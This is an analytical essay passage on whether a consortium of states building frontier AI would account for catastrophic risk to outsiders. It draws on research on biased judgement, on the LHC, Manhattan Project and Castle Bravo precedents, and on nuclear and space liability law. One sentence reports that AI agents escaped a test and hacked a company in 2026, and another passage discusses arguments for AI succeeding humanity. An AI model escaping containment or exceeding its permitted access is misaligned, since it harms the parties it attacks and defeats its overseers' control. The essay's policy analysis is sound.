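Some leaders expect people to keep AI under control because the danger is so great. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Lex Fridman in 2025 that the underlying risk was quite high, but he was optimistic because humanity would rise to meet it. He could be right, since people do work harder on problems that frighten them. But a board that relied on others to respond might see no need to respond itself.

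Others regard the warnings as hype. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support the percentages. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and the machine-learning professor Eric Xing doubts that an AI system could easily produce a working super-pathogen. These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, whether it is 10% or 0.1%.

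A third belief is that nothing has gone badly wrong so far. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer" predictions of a rapid take-off had failed. Similar reasoning misled NASA's managers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. They had treated earlier flights that survived damaged seals as evidence of safety. After the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

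Leaders have had less reason to feel reassured since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The September declaration cited such incidents. Tan argues that small disasters will not slow a race, because the winner still gets the prize. A consortium without rivals could slow down after a small disaster without losing the prize.

### Reasons to think it would matter less

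Leaders who accept the probability can still discount the loss. One argument for doing so is that people now alive will die without the cures AI may bring, as in Bostrom's model. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. In 2025 his firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. That is consistent with his stated belief, but he also invests in AI companies, so we can't tell from his conduct which motive mattered more.

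A few people would accept AI systems as humanity's heirs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that AI would inevitably take over from humans and that we should prepare for this rather than fear it. Musk says Larry Page, Google's co-founder, once called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds, and that their quarrel helped persuade him to co-found OpenAI.

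In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller defends replacing humans with artificial beings because they might live much better lives than ours. His argument depends on the successors being conscious and living well, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It also gives a consortium no reason to hurry, since a careful developer would be more likely to produce such successors. Many of the people they replaced would also object.

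Leaders might also expect to survive. Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he kept supplies and had land in California he could flee to, though he later told the *Atlantic* that no gas mask would help if AI went badly wrong. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official under President Reagan, is a clearer example from government. He told the journalist Robert Scheer that most Americans could survive a nuclear war if they dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. The administration asked Congress for a large civil-defence programme, but there is little direct evidence that faith in shelters made it accept a greater risk of war.

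Religious belief might have a similar effect, though politicians seldom say openly that an afterlife makes a catastrophe less serious. David Barker and David Bearce (2013) found in American survey data that people who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to support strong government action on climate change, even after controlling for party and other differences. That belief differs somewhat from belief in an afterlife, because it shortens the future that people expect on Earth. The result is also a correlation, and many religious people think they have a duty to protect creation.

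### Believing what pays

People engage in motivated reasoning when they judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion. The economist Guy Mayraz (2011) tested this by showing people charts of past wheat prices and asking them to predict a later price. He paid one group, the "farmers", more if the later price was high, and another group, the "bakers", more if it was low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy, and neither could influence the price. The farmers still predicted higher prices than the bakers, even when the accuracy bonus was larger.

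Jan Engelmann and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 participants identified visual patterns. Participants were less accurate at recognising patterns that could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. This bias grew when the patterns were harder to read. Paying more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the answer clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns brought gains, so there is more consistent evidence that people deny outcomes they fear than that they believe in outcomes that would enrich them.

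Expertise does not remove the problem, and neither does having one's own money at stake. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2002) gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous sets of accounts. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied the home purchases of 400 managers who dealt in mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. These managers were no better than lawyers or other financial analysts at avoiding the housing bubble, which suggests that they believed in the product they sold.

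In another such experiment, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish local politicians to compare the performance of two service providers, such as schools. When the researchers labelled one provider public and the other private, the politicians often misread figures that conflicted with their views. Giving them more evidence made them rely more on their prior attitudes.

None of these experiments put a cabinet or board in charge of a technology that could kill millions. Participants decided alone, within minutes and for small sums, while governments can take months and hire people to challenge them. Real decision-makers probably share the bias, but perhaps not to the same degree. Cabinets also get much of their evidence from people with a stake in the answer, a handicap most participants did not have. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey complained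 that officials depend on industry and cannot evaluate its systems independently. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

### Would many states judge better than one?

A convenient belief can still be true. If the actual risk were 3%, a consortium in our example would be right to go ahead even if it profited from doing so. Some good forecasters are also sceptical that the risk is large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. But both groups expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad much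 later than it did, and the superforecasters were further off.

Joint decisions can correct individual errors, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several well-meaning parties can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, and that party is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

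Suppose nine states each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If any of them could deploy it alone, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If deployment needed a majority of five, the chance would fall below 0.1%. Giving every state a veto would make a wrong approval even rarer, but a single mistaken state could then block a safe system. If each state also had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe system to be dangerous, that would happen 61% of the time.

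This protection depends on the states making different mistakes. If all nine relied on one safety assessment by the consortium's own developers, and that assessment had a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time. Unequal votes, such as the American majority in MacAskill's plan, would weaken the protection further.

Discussion among like-minded people can strengthen a shared bias. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss subjects including a climate treaty, in separate groups of liberals and conservatives. After the discussions, members of most groups agreed more with one another and held more extreme views. MacAskill's founders would be close allies who share an interest in the project's profits, so their agreement that a system was safe would be weaker evidence than the same judgment from nine states with different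 interests.

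## How have earlier projects treated risks they imposed on the rest of the world?

The closest match to an AI consortium is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which belongs jointly to its member states. Those states had to judge the safety of a project that some people feared could destroy the planet. Two older cases are the wartime fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and the fallout from testing hydrogen bombs in the open air. In all three cases, the possible harm extended beyond the decision-makers.

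### The Large Hadron Collider

When CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, it had 20 member states, all European, with about 7% of the world's population. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case* that each member has one vote on CERN's council and that most decisions need only a simple majority. The United States and some other countries were observers.

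CERN's member states had no obvious way to keep the benefits to themselves, because CERN published its results and physicists from many other countries used the collider. The physicists had more to gain than their governments did, because about half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN and cancelling the collider would have damaged many careers.

The LHC sends beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, examined four things that critics feared it might create:

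- a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth
- a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself
- a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand and destroy much of the universe
- a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that might break up protons

Their main reply was that cosmic rays with at least as much energy as the LHC's collisions had already struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes, without destroying it.

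This argument has a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would move very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's head-on collisions could leave a slow one behind. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They found eight white dwarfs with the right mass, age and magnetic field, all of which had survived.

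They did this partly for the sake of the far future. In one scenario, a black hole would need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, and they considered that too short to be reassuring. A government using an ordinary discount rate would have ignored a disaster so far in the future. But taking it seriously only required more calculation, not giving up the collider.

### A safety argument that kept changing

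Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how physicists changed their reasons for thinking black holes were no danger. In 1999, they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might make one if space had extra dimensions. A CERN safety panel then argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly. A year later, William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory behind Hawking radiation, co-wrote a paper questioning it. In the 2008 review, physicists still expected black holes to evaporate, but used the evidence from stars in case they did not.

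The reviewers reached the same conclusion each time, which might mean that they had decided on it beforehand. It might also mean that the collider was safe for several reasons, and the 2008 argument was certainly stronger than the 1999 one.

Ellis and his co-authors call the 2003 panel independent. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review from five physicists, at least four of whom worked in CERN's own theory division. Mangano, one of the five, helped to review an argument he had helped to write. Giddings worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post.

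The assurances also grew stronger as the work moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance". The safety review found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's scientific policy committee said the evidence excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes.

In 2010, John Ellis, one of the reviewers, told *Physics World* that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter, and he added that the community had a right to see CERN demonstrate it. Still, a review gives outsiders little reassurance when the reviewers expect only one answer.

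CERN would have struggled to find experts with no stake in the collider. A consortium with a monopoly on frontier AI would find this even harder, because it would employ many of the people who understood its systems and forbid everyone else from building similar ones.

### Critics and lawsuits

In August 2008, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that Giddings and Mangano had not ruled out a small risk, and proposed raising the LHC's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano answered one of his two main arguments within 19 days and did not address the other. The LHC did reach higher energies slowly, but because of an electrical fault rather than Plaga's proposal. The fault damaged 53 magnet units shortly after the launch, and CERN ran the machine well below its designed energy until 2015.

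Other critics went to court. A Swiss lawsuit failed because CERN's treaties with its host countries protect it from being sued. A plaintiff in Germany wanted the government to use its CERN membership to block full-power operation, but the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order, in an email that gave no reasons. In Hawaii, two plaintiffs demanded an environmental review from the US government, which had helped pay for the LHC. The judge ruled in 2008 that this involvement was too small to give her jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate concerned more people than just physicists.

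Only the Hawaiian case came from outside the member states. Citizens of member states also failed to stop the project, so a country's membership in a consortium does not guarantee its citizens a way to challenge it. Johnson suggests that judges who cannot follow the physics could examine the people behind it, including their biases, their working culture and how well their earlier assurances had held up.

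Questions from the public and the press led CERN to commission the 2008 review. Outsiders therefore got a better safety argument but had no say in whether it was good enough.

### How small a risk is small enough?

Before the LHC, physicists had a similar dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One team used observations of exploding stars to show that the chance of a strangelet disaster over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this limit safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limit by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

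Brookhaven's reviewers at first described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew this description after Kent criticised it. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new government approval for the project based on the revised report. He stresses that these figures are upper limits, and that the true risk may well have been zero.

For comparison, Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident killing about five people below one in a million. The same standard would limit the risk of an accident killing everyone alive to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then supposed that 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each living to 100. On those assumptions, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives, and counting them would lower the limit to 10⁻²² a year.

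Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a looser standard, under which a collider would be acceptable if it was less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Kent objects that a natural danger does not normally justify adding an avoidable one. He accepts that a collider's benefits might justify some risk, but says its defenders had instead claimed that the risk was negligible.

The American judge Richard Posner weighed the benefits of the RHIC particle collider against its risks in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One* (Parson 2007) describes the book as applying cost-benefit analysis to four extreme risks. Posner assumed that RHIC would cost $1.7 billion and produce research benefits worth $2.1 billion, for a net benefit of $400 million. He put the risk of disaster at one in a million over ten years and the loss from extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. This made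 the expected loss $500 million, leaving the project with a net loss of $100 million.

Physicists at Harvard unanimously rejected Posner's calculation, according to The Harvard Crimson. One of them, Gerald Gabrielse, pointed out that cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Posner had anticipated this reply and argued that collisions on the Moon were less likely than head-on ones to produce strange matter.

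Posner's result is also very sensitive to his assumptions. He valued each life at only $50,000, because he thought people would pay disproportionately little to avoid a very small risk. Johnson shows that with $35,000 per life and somewhat larger research benefits, RHIC has a net benefit of $1.1 billion. At $5 million per life, a more usual figure, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk would be $30 billion even without counting future generations. Posner included those generations by doubling the loss, whereas Kent's estimate would multiply it by about 10 million.

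### When the safety argument might be wrong

A report that gives a tiny probability of disaster may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the probability in the report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true probability as:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is wrong, the true risk is slightly above one in a million.

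Ord and his co-authors supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, which limits the risk of disaster to about 1.5 in 10 million. They generously assumed that only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's is seriously wrong. Even then, the chance of disaster if CERN's argument was wrong would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

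The actual chance could be far lower, because a mistake about white dwarfs would not stop black holes from evaporating. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments that could back one another up. But RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in its safety case. If colliders or cosmic rays often destroyed planets, only people on lucky planets would be left to study the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a very low risk.

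One objection to worrying about such tiny probabilities is that it could forbid almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this hardly applies to AI, because people's estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If the claimed risk is 10%, a small chance of error in the argument changes little. If a consortium claimed a risk of one in a million, the chance of error would matter much more, and the consortium would have no evidence like that from cosmic rays to show that similar events had already occurred safely in nature.

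### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues planning the American atomic bomb that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and work on the bomb continued.

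Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller produced the best-known written analysis in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, even under extreme assumptions about how readily nitrogen would fuse. They left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and recommended further work.

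Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. He said calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent doubts that any real calculation could have produced such a number, and Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. But Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, so he may have considered a risk of that size acceptable.

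With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. About 420 of them would have been American, compared with the roughly 400,000 Americans who died in the war. A government that counted only its own citizens could easily have accepted the risk if it thought the bomb would shorten the war.

The physicists discussed the danger among themselves, and Robert Serber later recalled that it also appeared in a document sent to Washington, where officials kept asking about it. The project's secrecy kept the public and most other governments from objecting. Britain, a partner in the project, could veto using the bomb against another country. It consented to that use in July 1945, but the agreement did not require its consent to a test.

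The scientists would have died along with everyone else, and they checked the risk before going ahead. Their calculations found no serious danger, so we can't learn from this case whether they would have stopped for the sake of outsiders.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it reached 15, about 1,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The designers had thought that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would play almost no part in the explosion, but it contributed much of the energy. Ord and colleagues treat this as an example of experts making a serious modelling error even when they know the stakes are high.

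The unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and the number who died from it is disputed. It reached Marshall Islanders on Rongelap and Utirik, and American forces evacuated them only after it had fallen on them. It also fell on the 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat that had been outside the official danger zone. Their radio operator died that September.

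The United States decided to test nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands and received the military benefit. It governed the islands on behalf of the United Nations, but the islanders could not vote in American elections. In 1954 they petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped. The United States promised more precautions and kept testing there until 1958. It exploded smaller bombs in Nevada but kept its largest ones for the Pacific, so the people nearest to the largest explosions were mostly outsiders.

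### What brought about the test ban?

Protests from abroad began soon after Castle Bravo. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing in April 1954, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did not suspend testing until late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963, the three governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

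By then, their own citizens had good reason to object. Wind had carried fallout around the world, and researchers in St Louis had found radioactive strontium in American children's baby teeth. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit for the treaty to American campaigners, including Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also made both superpowers more willing to negotiate, and they hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

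Outsiders' views still had some influence. When Kennedy defended the test ban treaty on television, he said that testing polluted the air of all nations without their consent and made many countries regard every nuclear power as equally evil. He was competing with the Soviet Union for those countries' support, which gave their complaints more weight. A consortium without rivals would have less reason to seek outsiders' approval.

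The terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty seem to reflect the testing countries' concern for themselves more than for others. The treaty ended most of the fallout over their own territory but let them keep testing underground. France, which had not signed, kept testing in the atmosphere over Polynesia. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which in June 1973 told France to avoid tests that spread fallout to their territory while it considered the case. France tested again that summer, then moved its tests underground after 1974.

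Foreign protests probably helped bring about the ban, but they had achieved little before citizens of the testing countries joined in. The treaty came five years after the last American explosion in the Marshall Islands, too late to protect the islanders from those tests.

### Famous cases and rivals

These three cases are not a random sample, because people remember projects that caused a disaster or raised fears of a spectacular one, and tend to forget plans that governments quietly dropped. For example, in 1958 American officials proposed using hydrogen bombs to dig a harbour in Alaska. The Inupiat people living nearby objected, scientists found that fallout could contaminate Inupiat food, and the government shelved the plan in 1962. A list with more abandoned projects might show decision-makers taking more notice of the people they put at risk.

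The sample also cannot include a project that ended the world, since nobody would be left to describe it. Humanity's survival after the first atomic test and the start of the LHC therefore cannot show that the people in charge usually make such decisions well.

Rivalry makes the two nuclear cases harder to apply to a consortium with a monopoly. Germany had surrendered before the first atomic test, but the United States was still at war with Japan. The Soviet Union had first tested a thermonuclear bomb less than a year before Castle Bravo. American leaders might have accepted less risk to others if they had faced no enemy. CERN's nearest rival was a less powerful collider in Illinois, and losing a scientific race to it would not have threatened any member state's security. But the risk at CERN was probably tiny or zero, so its members never had to choose between a large benefit for themselves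 and a serious danger to everyone else.

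## Can liability make a consortium pay for harm to others?

In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the harm that Castle Bravo's fallout had done to the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew and the Japanese fishing industry. It offered the money as an expression of regret and accepted no legal duty to pay. The Marshall Islanders waited until 1986, when their government and the United States settled all their claims in return for a $150 million fund. A tribunal created under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion, which the fund could not cover, and American courts refused to make the United States pay the rest.

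A government that decides for itself how much to pay outsiders it harms has little reason to consider that harm before it acts. Liability, a legal duty to compensate the people one harms, could give it that reason.

### How liability changes the decision

Suppose the household with the wood stove could pay €200 a year to have its chimney swept, which would cut the chance of fire from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand. Sweeping would reduce the household's own expected loss from €200 a year to €20, a saving of only €180, so it would not have the chimney swept. If a court would also make it pay for fire damage to the other nine houses, sweeping would cut its expected loss from €2,000 a year to €200. The household would then have the chimney swept and keep the stove, and the terrace as a whole would be €100 a year better off.

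Liability can work even if the household doesn't care about its neighbours, but the household must be able to pay them. If the fire destroyed its home and left it with €10,000 in savings, its expected payment to the neighbours would be only €10 a year, and it would again leave the chimney unswept. The neighbours must also be able to sue, which means finding a court with power over the household and proving that the stove started the fire.

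A consortium of states could pay far more in damages than most companies could. MacAskill's nine founding states produce about $51 trillion a year. But they would be much harder to sue.

In the main example, full liability for outsiders' losses would lower the members' limit from 30.8% to 8.2%. That is below the world's limit of 10% because the members would pay for outsiders' losses but receive nothing for outsiders' gains.

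### What nuclear law covers

*Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper, describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Under most nuclear laws, a plant's operator must pay for an accident even if it was not at fault, and must carry insurance. In return, many countries cap the operator's total liability.

The American rules come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each plant site carries $500 million of insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge brings the cap to about $16.3 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

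International treaties set much lower minimums. The revised Paris Convention, which covers 16 mostly European countries, requires at least €700 million from the operator. Most of its members also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which uses public money to raise the total to €1.5 billion (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents*, 2021).

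The revised Vienna Convention sets the minimum for nuclear operators' liability at 300 million special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit worth about $1.40 in late 2021. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has the same national minimum and adds a shared fund, currently SDR 117.9 million, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

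The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was far more expensive. The Japan Times (2023) reported that government bonds to support compensation were expected to reach ¥15.4 trillion, or about $110 billion at the time. This amount includes payments to victims and decontamination but not dismantling the reactors, so it roughly matches the damage that liability law covers.

The table shows how much of that sum each limit would cover. The last column applies that share to outsiders' losses in our main example.

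| Limit | Amount | Share of Fukushima compensation costs | Highest risk members would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0% | 30.8% |
| Revised Vienna minimum | $0.4 billion | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| Supplementary Compensation minimum and fund | $0.6 billion | 0.5% | 30.3% |
| Revised Paris minimum | $0.8 billion | 0.7% | 30.2% |
| Revised Paris with Brussels funds | $1.7 billion | 1.5% | 29.5% |
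| Price-Anderson, one reactor | $16.3 billion | 15% | 21.7% |
| Price-Anderson, three reactors | $47.8 billion | 43% | 14% |
| Full liability | $110 billion | 100% | 8.2% |

Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, so the Congressional Research Service's figure of $47.8 billion for a three-reactor accident is the closest American comparison. The treaty minimums would barely affect the members' decision. Even the American cap of $16.3 billion would matter little in a much larger disaster, since it is less than 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss.

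### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japanese law set no cap on liability, but it required the plant's operator, TEPCO, to have only ¥120 billion of cover, less than 1% of the eventual bill. TEPCO could not pay the rest alone, so the government borrowed money to keep it solvent. According to RNA News, Japan's Board of Audit found that the government had yet to recover about ¥8 trillion of the ¥13.5 trillion in bonds issued by then. TEPCO and other electricity companies are gradually repaying the money, so companies that did not cause the accident share the burden.

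With government support, victims received far more than TEPCO could have paid. But before the accident, TEPCO could not have expected to lose more than it owned, even though its legal liability was unlimited. A consortium would need to secure the money for compensation in advance, perhaps by depositing it with an institution its members did not control.

### How the rules treat foreign victims

Some countries give foreign victims weaker claims. Finland's nuclear operators have unlimited liability for damage inside Finland but owe at most €1.2 billion for damage abroad, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The liability limit for the US Department of Energy's nuclear activities is about $16.6 billion inside the United States and $2 billion outside it.

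Other rules are more generous to outsiders. Sweden's reactor operators have unlimited liability to victims in Sweden, its Nordic neighbours and any country without nuclear installations. The revised Paris Convention also lets people in non-member countries without nuclear installations claim compensation. Such countries cannot offer similar protection in return, which suggests that a group of states can give outsiders legal rights without reciprocity.

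However, only people in member countries can draw on the extra public money under the Brussels convention. Claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, under that country's law. If a consortium followed this model, outsiders would have to ask a member state's judges to rule against a project in which that state had a stake.

Joining a compensation treaty need not be expensive for poorer countries. In January 2026 the parties to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation agreed that states without reactors should no longer have to contribute to its shared fund. Every party must still ratify the amendment. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) estimates that the change would reduce the fund by only about £4,000. An AI compensation treaty could let outside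 states join for free and divide the cost among the states running the project.

### The value of a cap

A liability cap gives operators a subsidy, because they don't have to insure against damage above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to measure this subsidy in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990). They extrapolated the cost of full cover from what operators paid for insurance below the cap. Their estimates ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In a 1998 paper with the same title, Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

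Anthony Heyes later warned in the magazine Regulation (2002) that both estimates, including his own, were unreliable. Both depended on insurers knowing the true probability of a very rare accident and setting the right price. Insurers would probably know even less about a catastrophe caused by a new AI system.

Supporters of the American system argue that it pays victims quickly and reliably. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The cap on liability also helped persuade investors to build the industry, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Heyes replies that an industry's need for a subsidy doesn't justify one without an explanation of why the activity is worth having and why investors would not otherwise pay for it.

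AI might meet that test, since innovators usually keep only a small part of the value they create. If the members received 45% of the benefits and still bore 20% of the losses, full liability would lower their limit to 4.8%, less than half the world's limit of 10%. Their limit would match the world's if they were liable for 31% of outsiders' losses. A cap on liability can therefore correct excessive caution, but a cap set at the treaty minimums would be much too low in our example. The argument about investors is also weaker for a consortium that can raise money from taxpayers, although MacAskill's would sell some of its equity.

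### Falling satellites

States accepted a stricter rule for space launches. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault and without a cap. The victims' government can bring the claim for them, so they do not have to sue a foreign state themselves.

In January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only about C$6 million, leaving out expenses such as regular salaries that it would have had to pay anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent.

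The settlement shows that one powerful state can obtain money from another, but the sum was tiny. If negotiations fail, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. No launching state has faced a claim for an accident on the scale of Fukushima, so it is unknown whether one would pay a claim that large.

When several states launch an object together, the convention also lets the victims' government demand the full amount from any of them. If an international organisation that has accepted the convention, such as the European Space Agency, launches the object and doesn't pay within six months, its member states can be liable too. An AI treaty with the same rule would let outsiders claim from the richest member without working out which state caused the accident.

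### Suing an international organisation

A consortium might instead have the immunity from lawsuits that international organisations usually have. The Swiss lawsuit over CERN's collider failed because CERN has immunity. So does ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in France. Its 2006 founding agreement requires it to compensate people for damage when it is legally liable, but without waiving its immunity. The members are not liable for what ITER does. If compensation exceeds ITER's budget and insurance, the members must agree unanimously before ITER can raise more money.

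Immunity has a legitimate purpose, which is to prevent the host country's courts from controlling a project that belongs to many states. But immunity can also leave victims with no remedy. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. The UN apologised in 2016 and proposed spending $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but it relied on voluntary contributions and raised only a small part of that sum.

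Victims may also be unable to collect compensation from an organisation's member states. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not recover the debts from the council's member states, though those states later paid part of the money in a settlement. A consortium could face the same dispute unless its treaty made its members liable from the start.

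### Proposals for AI developers

Private AI companies lack this immunity, but foreign victims still face serious obstacles. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient might be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unclear. Tran also warns that people in countries with weak courts and insurance markets may have less chance of compensation.

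The European Commission tried to make such claims easier in 2022 by proposing an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what its AI system produced or failed to produce. Victims would still have had to prove that the system's output, or lack of one, had caused the damage. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The Commission withdrew it that October. The proposal did not even include general strict liability (a duty to pay regardless of fault), so an AI consortium's members might find it even harder to agree on unlimited liability.

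The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it covers products on the market or in service, so it might not help people harmed by a model that a developer was still testing.

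*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for AI developers based on nuclear law. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents and for events that could easily have caused one. The law would cap their liability well above what they could pay themselves and require them to carry insurance for it. An insurer that saw a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of paying out $200 billion would charge the developer at least $200 million a year. A developer that underestimated the danger could therefore still have to pay for it in advance.

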